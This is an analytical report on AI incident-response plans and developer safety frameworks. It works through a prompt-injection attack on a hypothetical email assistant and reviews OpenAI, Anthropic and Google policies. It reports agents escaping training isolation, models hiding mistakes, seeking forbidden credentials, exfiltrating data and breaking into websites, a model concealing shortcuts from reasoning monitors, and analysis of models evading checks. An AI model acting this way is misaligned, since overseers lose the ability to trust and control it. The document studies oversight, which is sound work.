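The four hours have to count from the start of the attack, because the starting point matters at least as much as the deadline. A company that takes two days to discover an attack will have about 43 victims, even if it acts within four hours of discovering it.

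A single confirmed leak would be a poor trigger for switching off sending. Many victims would learn of a leak only when someone impersonated them at the bank, perhaps weeks later. The company also expects about 15 leaks even in a normal year, so if every leak came to light, it would switch off sending more than once a month. A single leak should still lead to an investigation and a notice to the victim.

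The drafts that users reject give a faster warning. Suppose the confirmation screen has a button labelled "I didn't ask for this", which passes the draft to the security team, and half of the users who reject a bad draft press it. In normal times the team would get one report every five or six days. During the attack it would get 90 a day, and the fifth would arrive after about 80 minutes. That leaves a little over two and a half hours for the response, and the company can write its commitment accordingly:

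> When users report five unrequested drafts within 24 hours, the security officer on duty will stop the assistant from sending anything to new addresses. The officer will do this for all users within two and a half hours of the fifth report, and does not need anyone's approval.

A patient attacker could send few enough messages to avoid setting off this trigger for weeks, so the company also needs a slower one, which it can derive from its limit of 20 obeyed injections a month. At that rate, users would send about nine reports in 30 days. But chance alone would produce nine or more reports in about one normal month in ten, so nine reports justify an investigation but not a shutdown. Severity levels let the plan make this distinction.

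| Severity | Trigger | Response | Deadline | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Nine reports in 30 days | Investigate the cause and publish the finding | Ten business days | Head of product security |
| High | Five reports in 24 hours | Stop sending to new addresses | Two and a half hours | Security officer on duty |
| Critical | Data still leaving after that restriction | Disconnect the assistant from all mailboxes | 30 minutes | Security officer on duty |

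Counting reports doesn't suit every pathway. When users in a mental health crisis may come to harm, the company can't wait for a fifth case. It can make one credible report of a death or serious injury the trigger, and promise that clinicians will review the conversations within a day. The report may well come from a relative or a journalist. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, lists support tickets, regulators and the press among the ways OpenAI may learn of an incident.

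### Who can switch it off

With a deadline of two and a half hours, the security officer can't wait for a committee to meet. Campos and colleagues want every risk to have an owner, a single person responsible for managing it. They also want the board to oversee senior managers and independent auditors to challenge their decisions. In the email assistant's plan, the owner would need deputies for nights and holidays. All of them would need the power to restrict the product first and explain afterwards. A more senior manager could reverse a restriction, but should have to write down why.

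OpenAI divides authority differently when it decides on safeguards for its most capable models. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee provides oversight. This process suits a decision about releasing a model, which can wait a few weeks for debate, but it would be a poor way to handle an attack in progress.

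OpenAI published timings from a real case in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), its account of its safety measures from training to public release. According to a Japanese news report on that account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an agent in training got around its isolation on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. Stopping the work took two and a half hours.

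OpenAI now has a system called Control Room, which stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. It also stops the output if Control Room itself fails. The email assistant could be designed the same way, so that it sends nothing while the confirmation screen isn't working. But in September most of the time passed after a person had started looking, and a faster switch wouldn't shorten that stage. A plan can shorten it by settling beforehand who decides and how much evidence is enough.

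### Repair, notice and the public account

Containment leaves the weakness in place, so the company has to show that its repair works before it restores sending. If the attacker keeps sending 500 messages a day and users still stop 90% of the drafts, staying within the risk tolerance means the assistant can obey no more than about 0.13% of the messages, down from 40%. To show this with 95% confidence, the company would need about 2,300 test attacks in a row without a failure.

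The test attacks should include new wordings written by people who did not build the repair. Even if the repair passes, the company would be wise to restore sending for a small share of users first. If that share is 1%, a failed repair would cause about one leak every five days instead of 20 a day. If the repair never reaches the pass mark, the company has to keep the restriction.

Meanwhile, the company should tell each affected user which document left the mailbox, when, and where it went, so that the user can warn the bank. It can do this only if it kept good logs. Other people whose details were in the documents are harder to reach. Searching the mailbox for a sister's address would be a further intrusion, but the company could ask the user's permission to search or supply a message for the user to forward.

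Dozens of US state attorneys general wrote to 14 AI companies about the psychological harms of chatbots, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags ‘High’ Cyber Risk as State AGs Warn Industry*. They called for incident procedures like those in cybersecurity, including timely disclosure to users and documented steps for responding. Some laws also set deadlines for telling the authorities about incidents, but a company can promise to tell its users sooner.

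The public account should give the times of the first hostile message, the fifth report and the restriction, along with the number of victims, the cause, and the results of the test after the repair. The times let readers check whether the officer met the deadline. The company then has to revise its threat model, whose forecast was based on the assistant obeying only 2% of attacks.

### OpenAI's disclosure procedure

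In September 2026 OpenAI set itself deadlines for publishing cases in which a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend (*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). According to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, any employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review, and the case then goes onto one of three tracks. OpenAI says it will publish cases that are "ready for disclosure" within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve. Larger investigations, generally of complex cases that involve other organisations, will take longer.

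An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose a case but is overruled can take it to senior leadership. OpenAI may publish a first notice before it has finished investigating. It also allows itself to delay the details for security or legal reasons, or for responsible disclosure, which gives the owner of a flawed system time to fix the flaw before it is made public. Along with the procedure, OpenAI described six incidents in which models hid mistakes, looked for credentials they weren't allowed to use, or moved data outside the places where they were supposed to work.

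Six business days is a real commitment because it is specific enough for OpenAI to clearly miss. But OpenAI chooses the track for each case, and the cases that most seriously affect other organisations are likely to end up on the slowest one, where neither deadline applies. To check whether OpenAI met the deadlines on the other two tracks, an outsider would need to know when the period began. The permitted delays are sensible, because publishing a vulnerability in another company's system before that company has fixed it would help attackers. OpenAI could make the delays harder to abuse by promising to state afterwards how long each one lasted and why.

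The procedure deals with telling the public, which is only one part of remediation. A leak of bank statements after an outsider's attack might not count as misalignment, so a company with a similar procedure would still need a separate commitment for the email assistant.

OpenAI adopted the procedure voluntarily. While the company was drafting it, Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" and that expanding the law would be a more durable solution.

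The November account goes further in one respect. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI says that it investigates every breach of a safeguard, even if it caused no harm, and that it looks for cases of misalignment rather than waiting for employees to report them. This is good practice. In the attack on the email assistant, nine out of ten injections that the assistant obeyed ended harmlessly on the confirmation screen, and those cases warned the company.

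The November account is more cautious about disclosure, promising it where possible and appropriate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that disagreements over whether to disclose go to the Safety Advisory Group. Both that group and senior leadership are part of OpenAI, so if they keep a case quiet, the public may never learn that anyone disagreed. If OpenAI published yearly counts of the cases employees flagged and the cases it withheld, the public could at least see how often this happens.

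### Why companies hesitate to withdraw a product

Even with a good plan, the people in charge will have reasons to delay restricting or withdrawing a product. Customers may depend on it, like a travel agency that uses the assistant to send every booking. O'Brien and colleagues point to the financial, legal and reputational damage a company can suffer by restricting a model. A withdrawal draws attention to the fault, and the company's lawyers may worry that it looks like an admission. A careful company may also lose customers to less careful rivals.

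Delaying a model's release costs money, but it is easier than withdrawing the model later because customers have not yet built anything on it. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI has delayed models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

A plan can make acting on an alarm less disruptive by letting the security officer block only the risky tasks. Suppose 3% of the assistant's 2 million daily tasks involve sending something to a new address. If the officer blocks these for six hours over a false alarm, about 15,000 tasks fail, and users can do most of them by hand. Disconnecting the assistant entirely for the same period would disrupt 500,000 tasks. An officer who can choose the narrower restriction has much less reason to wait for certainty before acting.

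O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers agree with business customers in advance on the restrictions developers may impose. If the travel agency's contract lets the company turn off sending without notice, the agency has weaker grounds for a claim and a good reason to keep another way of sending bookings. The company can also agree beforehand to exempt customers whose work is critical to safety, though each exemption leaves some people exposed to the attack.

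Competition is harder to plan for. Because most agents run on a few families of models, wording that gets past one assistant may well get past its rivals. O'Brien and colleagues want companies, regulators and standards bodies to develop a common approach, including secure channels for sharing information about threats. The email assistant's maker could promise to send the attack to its model developer and competitors on the day it confirms the attack. A rival that ignored the warning and kept its product running could no longer claim that it hadn't known about the attack.

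The plan can also help or hurt the company's legal position. Claimants can hold the company to a published deadline, but a company that received 90 reports in a day and left sending switched on because it had no plan would struggle to explain that to a court.

### Promises to act and promises to consider acting

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan with procedures for detecting incidents, judging their severity and finding their causes. Response teams will, "if necessary, take action to mitigate and contain incidents", and OpenAI "may also conduct a retrospective if needed" afterwards. This wording commits OpenAI only to consider acting, so it could look into an incident, decide that action was unnecessary and do nothing without breaking its commitment. The framework mentions legal deadlines for reporting to the authorities but sets none for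 containment or repair.

OpenAI's framework also promises that OpenAI will not deploy a model without further safeguards if the model's residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. But OpenAI decides whether the risk is acceptable, so an outsider would find it hard to show a breach. Exact deadlines can have a similar weakness. A company that promises to switch off sending within four hours of *confirming* an attack can gain time by being slow to confirm it. Counting the four hours from when a set number of reports has arrived leaves less room for delay, provided that someone outside the company can see the count.

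Companies have decent reasons for cautious wording. OpenAI's framework covers everything from cyberattacks to models that escape human control, and it would be foolish to set the response to every such incident in advance. A rigid rule can also do harm. If a clinic uses the email assistant to send urgent test results to new patients, stopping those messages could be worse than the leaks it prevents.

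The company can deal with this by making the restriction the default and attaching a condition to any exception:

> The security officer may leave sending enabled for particular customers if stopping it would put someone in greater danger. The officer will record the reason at the time and send it to the board the next day. We will publish the reason, without naming the customer, within twelve business days.

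The officer can still spare the clinic, but has to justify doing so. Anyone who notices that some messages kept going out after the fifth report can look up the reason and judge whether it was good enough.

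## What do the largest AI developers publish?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a frontier safety framework and test results for their models. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, so its documents show most fully how a developer gets from a threat model to a judgement about residual risk.

### Anthropic's thresholds and plans

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since September 2023, including five times in 2026. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, was still current when Anthropic updated the policy's web page on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

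At the centre of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a table of four capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. Beside each one, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do itself and what it thinks every developer at that level should do. In shortened form, the table looks like this:

| Threshold | What the AI could do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
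|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | Keep its present filters, access controls and security, or better ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Replace the rare experts whom a weapons team would otherwise need | Extend those protections to more uses, and share warning signs with policymakers | The same argument, but for well-funded teams |
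| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely | Report on the models' abilities, tendencies and risk | A strong argument that the models won't do this |
| Automated research | Do the work of top research teams, or speed it up dramatically | Security research, full logs of AI development, alignment tests, reports with external review | A strong argument that covers outsiders, the company's own staff and the AI itself |

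These entries outline threat models, some of which are quite specific. For novel weapons, Anthropic considers a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates. AI would remove the team's need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, and the harm would be at least comparable to COVID-19. For automated research, Anthropic recommends controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from getting around the rules.

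In its recommendations, Anthropic asks companies for arguments instead of the specific controls listed in earlier versions of its policy, because it found such lists too rigid for models that don't exist yet. It admits that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good argument, and it would like outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate.

Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever its rivals do, but it won't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic promised in its first policy to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0.

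Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model, it promises to delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all the rivals with such models can make that argument and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless rival, when the commercial pressure to go ahead would be greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but that leaves the decision entirely to Anthropic.

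### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic counts this threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because AI is doing the research.

"Doubling" means that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that pace would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. Making researchers twice as productive wouldn't necessarily double the pace, since progress also depends on other things, such as computing power.

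In July 2026 Anthropic decided that its threshold isn't crossed when AI tools keep progress steady, even if progress would have slowed sharply without them. The earlier wording had left this case open. Although AI makes a dramatic difference in such a case, Anthropic wants to detect the start of a runaway acceleration, and a steady pace might continue. The reasoning is sensible, but the decision also made the threshold harder to cross at a time when Anthropic's models were getting close to it.

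Over the next four months, deciding whether a model had reached the threshold still required considerable judgement. In its August risk report, Anthropic concluded that its models had not reached it, though with less confidence than before. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), models now scored too well on Anthropic's best tests for those tests to tell them apart. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which METR treats as an early warning.

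On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold. On 10 November, it told prospective investors in an amended prospectus that the company had met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that both can be true because the system card is about one model, while the prospectus relies on what Anthropic expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The policy allows for this, since it refers to a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. But someone who read only the system card would have got the wrong idea about whether the company had met the threshold.

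### Goals that Anthropic grades itself

The policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy work. Anthropic calls them "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress", and says they are not hard commitments. The company may change the goals, but promises to try not to weaken one merely because it can't reach it.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives the company's old goals. One from February 2026 concerned jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic already paid outsiders to find jailbreaks through a bug bounty programme with hundreds of participants. By 1 January 2027, it wanted an internal method for testing its chemical and biological weapons filters that would find at least as much as all the participants combined, and it had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed.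 In October it declared the goal complete, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons filters between 20 April and 11 September.

This is a much better promise than "we continually improve our safeguards", because it has a date and a test that the company could have failed. However, Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself. Some goals are also easier to meet than they sound. Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had met its goal of launching several "moonshot" security projects, which is much easier than finishing them. It then replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves.

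### What goes into a risk report

According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company publishes a system card with each model release, a risk report every three to six months, and separate reports on model behaviour in between. The October report on model behaviour includes a case in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request.

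Each Anthropic risk report covers all the company's models in public use on a given date. It also covers any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. For each danger, Anthropic must describe the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk and review what has changed since the last report.

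If a new model is much riskier than anything Anthropic has already analysed, Anthropic must publish an additional analysis without waiting for the next report. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) did this for Claude Mythos Preview. For an internal model, the deadline is 30 days after Anthropic determines that the model poses the greater risk. A slow determination therefore makes the deadline later, as it does for a company that starts counting when it confirms an attack.

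The review of past practice has already led Anthropic to disclose a gap in its safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on those chats. Anthropic disclosed this in its August report and rated the danger higher than it had in February. Outsiders could hardly have discovered the gap themselves, so it probably became public only because Anthropic had a duty to report it.

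### How Anthropic argues that a risk is low

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long. Its longest argument is about the risk that a misaligned model with access to an organisation's systems might tamper with them in a way that makes later serious harm more likely. For example, a model could falsify the results of safety research. The argument covers Mythos 5 and a more capable internal model called Model 2.

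An argument like this is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A reader who learns only that a model passed 300 tests still has to work out how much that shows about the model's safety, which a safety case would explain.

Anthropic begins with eight pathways to catastrophe. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a walk-through of the argument, sorts them into four pairs: interfering with safety research, helping future misaligned models, escaping control, and doing harm inside other AI companies or governments. Anthropic then splits the total risk into three parts:

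*Total risk* = *risk through the eight pathways* + *risk through other pathways* + *risk from misalignment that someone engineered on purpose*

It divides the risk through the eight pathways again, by kind of misalignment. Some misalignment is already known. The unknown kind might be pervasive, appearing across many situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in a few. For each kind,

*risk* = *chance that it occurs* × *harm if it occurs* × *share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop*

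Seven of the eight numbered claims fill in these terms or cover the remaining parts of the total.

| Source of risk | Anthropic's claim about its size | Anthropic's claim about safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Known misalignment | Expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely to prevent catastrophe (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe (Claim 6) |
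| Unknown, context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence (Claim 4) | Likely to prevent catastrophe (Claim 5) |
| Other pathways | The eight pathways are sufficient (Claim 7) | |
| Engineered on purpose | Risk is low (Claim 8) | |

Claim 1 isn't in the table because it supports most of the others. The claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks that Anthropic relies on. If that is true, a dangerous model would probably have shown some sign of danger, so seeing none is good evidence of safety, but it means very little if the claim is false.

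This makes the formula less reassuring than it looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three things must all go wrong before a catastrophe: the model is misaligned, the tests miss it, and the safeguards fail to stop it. If each has an independent 10% chance, the chance of all three is 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is good at hiding, and that if it is, each failure has a 50% chance instead. The chance of all three rises to about 1.3%, and more than nine-tenths of that comes from the case where the model is good at hiding. Checking such an argument should therefore focus mostly on Claim 1.

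Anthropic lists four limitations of its assessment: models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, their abilities might change suddenly as they grow, they may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than expected. The report also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, which is a questionable reviewer because the assessment concerns whether Claude itself can be trusted.

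### Why the rating rose

Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to recent incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during tests. But *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a more careful explanation from Anthropic, which thought its claims still supported "very low" for the eight pathways but chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain.

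So the change reflects doubt about the argument more than a new estimate of the danger. Anthropic had argued that severe, pervasive misalignment was unlikely to arise unless someone trained a model to have it. According to the walk-through, Anthropic became less confident of this partly because OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic also disclosed that it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of an incident involving Mythos 5 at the UK's AI Security Institute.

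A simpler reason the total risk could no longer be called "very low" is that Claim 8 puts the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment at "low". As thezvi points out, a total can't be lower than one of its parts.

Numbering the claims lets critics say exactly where they disagree. Thezvi accepts that expected harm from known misalignment is low, at least if only catastrophes count, but rejects Claim 6, arguing that if pervasive misalignment exists undetected, Anthropic's checks have already failed, and it is hard to see why its other safeguards would work. That seems right, and Anthropic itself rates Claim 6 no higher than "somewhat likely".

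Thezvi's objection to Claim 5 draws on Anthropic's record. Part of the claim is that a model that meant harm would try repeatedly, that some attempts would happen where Anthropic was watching, and that Anthropic would notice at least one and step in. Yet according to thezvi, models in one set of tests had unintended internet access 141,006 times and in three cases broke into real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. These were tests, not everyday internal use, so the case doesn't refute Claim 5, but it counts against the assumption that Anthropic would notice an attempt.

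Claim 7 is the hardest to support, because nobody can list the dangers they haven't thought of. According to the walk-through, Anthropic comes close to arguing that it tried hard and these were the pathways it could think of. Thezvi adds that the threat model focuses on intentional harm and leaves out sloppy work and honest mistakes, although much of the damage in OpenAI's incident was incidental to what the models were trying to do.

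All this describes the remaining risk far more usefully than a bare assurance would, but it is much weaker as a plan for reducing that risk. The policy does not require Anthropic to restrict a model when a risk rating rises from "very low" to "low". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do in response. The board has to approve the decision only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models. Anthropic also promises either to keep its safeguards as described in its risk reports or to report noteworthy departures. It can therefore weaken a safeguard without breaking this promise, as long as it reports the change later.

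### What Anthropic redacts, and who sees the rest

Anthropic may redact a risk report to comply with the law, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or to keep dangerous information from the public. Since July it has had to disclose each redaction and try to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees see the full text and can object if the public version leaves out something important. All staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions.

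External review is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the redactions would prevent readers of the public version from properly judging the conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated research. People inside Anthropic's governance decide whether each condition is met. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a say in who sits on Anthropic's board, can also ask for a review at any time. Thezvi notes that it had not done so for the August report.

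Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting its board, and the trust has to approve them. Reviewers need experience in testing for dangerous capabilities and must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. Anthropic also rules out teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on companies like itself. These conditions limit whom Anthropic can choose, but it still selects the candidates for its own review.

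In a full review, the reviewers receive the report within a week of its going to the board, with only legally required redactions. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on the quality of the evidence and reasoning, where they disagree, and how to reduce the risk. They also judge whether the redactions were reasonable and whether any matter to a disagreement. They may not reveal confidential information, but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct.

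Outside reviews have varied in practice, and METR has done much of the work so far. METR staff saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version of the February report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions for their *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal version of the August report alone for the later *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of this review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

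Anthropic then improved the terms in October, when it began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company hardware and a workspace. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

METR could not publish everything Anthropic showed it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

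That is still quite valuable, because readers have much more reason to trust a reviewer that sometimes disagrees. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold for automated research five days before Anthropic announced that it had met that threshold.

It is unclear whether Anthropic's announcement triggers the compulsory review. The review depends on whether a model has crossed the threshold, but Anthropic based its announcement on what it expects from future models. The next risk report is due under the policy by mid-February 2027, and it should show how Anthropic interprets this rule. Separately, an outside party is to check about once a year whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

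### OpenAI's three layers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for deciding whether a model is safe enough to build and release. The April 2025 version covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create new ones. Harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

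The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 supplements the Preparedness Framework and explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties. It sorts dangers into four risk categories and three tiers, and contains the incident plan whose loose wording leaves OpenAI much freedom to decide whether to act. The system cards apply the Preparedness Framework to particular models and products, and give test results and the safeguards in place at launch. Readers need all three for a full picture. The Preparedness Framework explains what a capability level requires, the system card gives the level OpenAI assigned, and the Frontier Governance Framework covers what happens after an incident.

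OpenAI published guidelines on safety cases in September 2026. A safety case would mainly help outsiders judge whether a developer's reported results are good enough. For example, if a system card reports that a filter stopped 99% of dangerous requests, the safety case would explain whether that rate is sufficient.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its policy in response to rivals. Under the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, it may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Of these conditions, the public announcement would be the easiest for an outsider to check.

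### Google and the rest of the field

Google builds its Frontier Safety Framework around "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company acts to prevent it. Version 3, from September 2025, covers help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration of AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to misalignment. Google tests for early signs that a model is approaching a level, and reviews a safety case before launching a model that has reached one. It also warns that its adoption of these measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. All three companies have made some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do, which makes it harder to predict what any of them will do under pressure.

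Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) discloses a training mistake, which falls outside the usual headings of a safety playbook. During one training run, Google accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts it mentioned in its written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model had improved. Google concluded that it should not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The account is useful to other developers because it describes the mistake, the measurements and the change in practice.

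Most other developers' documents are shorter. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 concentrates on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. Meta commits to not releasing a model that would significantly help cause a catastrophe, and it would stop developing a model that could uniquely enable one. Deciding before release is especially important for models that anyone can download. Microsoft's framework from the same month rates risks from weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy on a four-step scale from low to critical, and requires safeguards to reduce any high or critical risk before deployment.

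xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went further than most in choosing numbers. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, it set itself the condition that a model must lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. Anyone with access to the model and the test can check this. But a model that lied 49% of the time would pass, so the precision of the number says little about whether it is a good one.

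In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. A model that crosses a "yellow line", which serves as an early warning, needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. A "red line" is one that a model must not cross, and crossing it calls for a halt. The framework links thresholds to responses more clearly than many Western frameworks do, but its effect depends on who decides that a model has crossed a line.

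### What falls outside

None of these frameworks would help much with the email assistant. Anthropic defines catastrophic risk as harm on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and deals with other concerns in its usage policy and elsewhere. The core threat models in its August report omit even cyberattacks, which thezvi finds odd. System cards come closer to everyday harms, since they often report tests for things like prompt injection, but they contain little about what the company will do for someone its product has harmed.

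The table compares the documents by the four parts of a playbook. For each company except Anthropic, it uses the framework version dated in the first column.

| Developer and documents | Threat model | Safeguards | Remediation | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: policy (July 2026), roadmap, risk report (August 2026), system cards | Four capability thresholds, with detailed pathways for misalignment | Current measures, plus dated goals | Delay in certain competitive situations; report departures from stated safeguards | Argued claim by claim, with a rating and external review |
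| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026), system cards | Three tracked capabilities in one framework, four risk categories in the other | Required at High and Critical levels, with results in system cards | Incident plan without deadlines for containment or repair | OpenAI decides what is acceptable |
| Google: Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), account of Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | Critical capability levels for misuse, AI research and misalignment | Security and deployment measures by level | Response when a model nears or reaches a level | Safety case, reviewed by Google |
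| Meta: Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Measures to reduce risk before release | Withhold the model or stop development | Judged against Meta's own risk levels |
| Microsoft: Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy | Required for high or critical risk | Hold back deployment until the risk falls | Reassessed after safeguards |
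| xAI: Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Malicious use and loss of control | Filters and training | Possible shutdown in an emergency | Benchmark scores with numerical limits |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory: Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (July 2025) | Misuse, loss of control, accidents and wider social risks | Stronger past a yellow line | Halt past a red line | Green, yellow or red zone |

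## What do companies publish about particular products?

Someone choosing an AI agent can easily find out what it does, but usually not how well its safeguards work. Staufer and colleagues measured this gap for their AI Agent Index. They started with 95 candidates and kept 30 that were widely used, open to the public and able to act with little supervision. For each agent they looked up 45 facts, such as which tools it can use, when it asks for approval and who has tested it.

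The researchers relied on websites, documentation, papers, demonstrations and emails with the companies, and did not attack the agents or run their own tests. A second researcher checked every entry, and the companies had four weeks to correct mistakes. Only 23% replied, and only four companies had anything substantial to add.

Eight of the 45 facts concerned safety and testing, making 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no information for 135 of these entries. Few agents had system cards, and the researchers found no results from the company's own safety tests for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with all eight entries filled, while Manus and Moonshot AI had one each.

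An empty entry doesn't prove that a company ran no tests, and some companies may have published more since the survey closed at the end of 2025. But customers have to rely on much the same public sources as the researchers did, so an unpublished test can't help them choose. Companies did better at giving people a way to report faults. Eighteen agents had a bug bounty or a procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities, which is at least the beginning of a remediation plan.

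### Prompt injection in AI browsers

Anthropic has published test results for its browser agent, Claude in Chrome, since the pilot version in 2025. The agent is an extension that lets the model click, type and fill in forms on websites for the user. The table gives the share of prompt injections that succeeded.

| Test | Model | Without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
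| 123 attacks, with Claude acting without approval | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Attacks specific to browsers, such as code hidden in form fields | Pilot version | 35.7% | 0% |
| Combinations of techniques known to work | Opus 4.8 | | Under 0.08% |
| The test first developed for the pilot | Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | |

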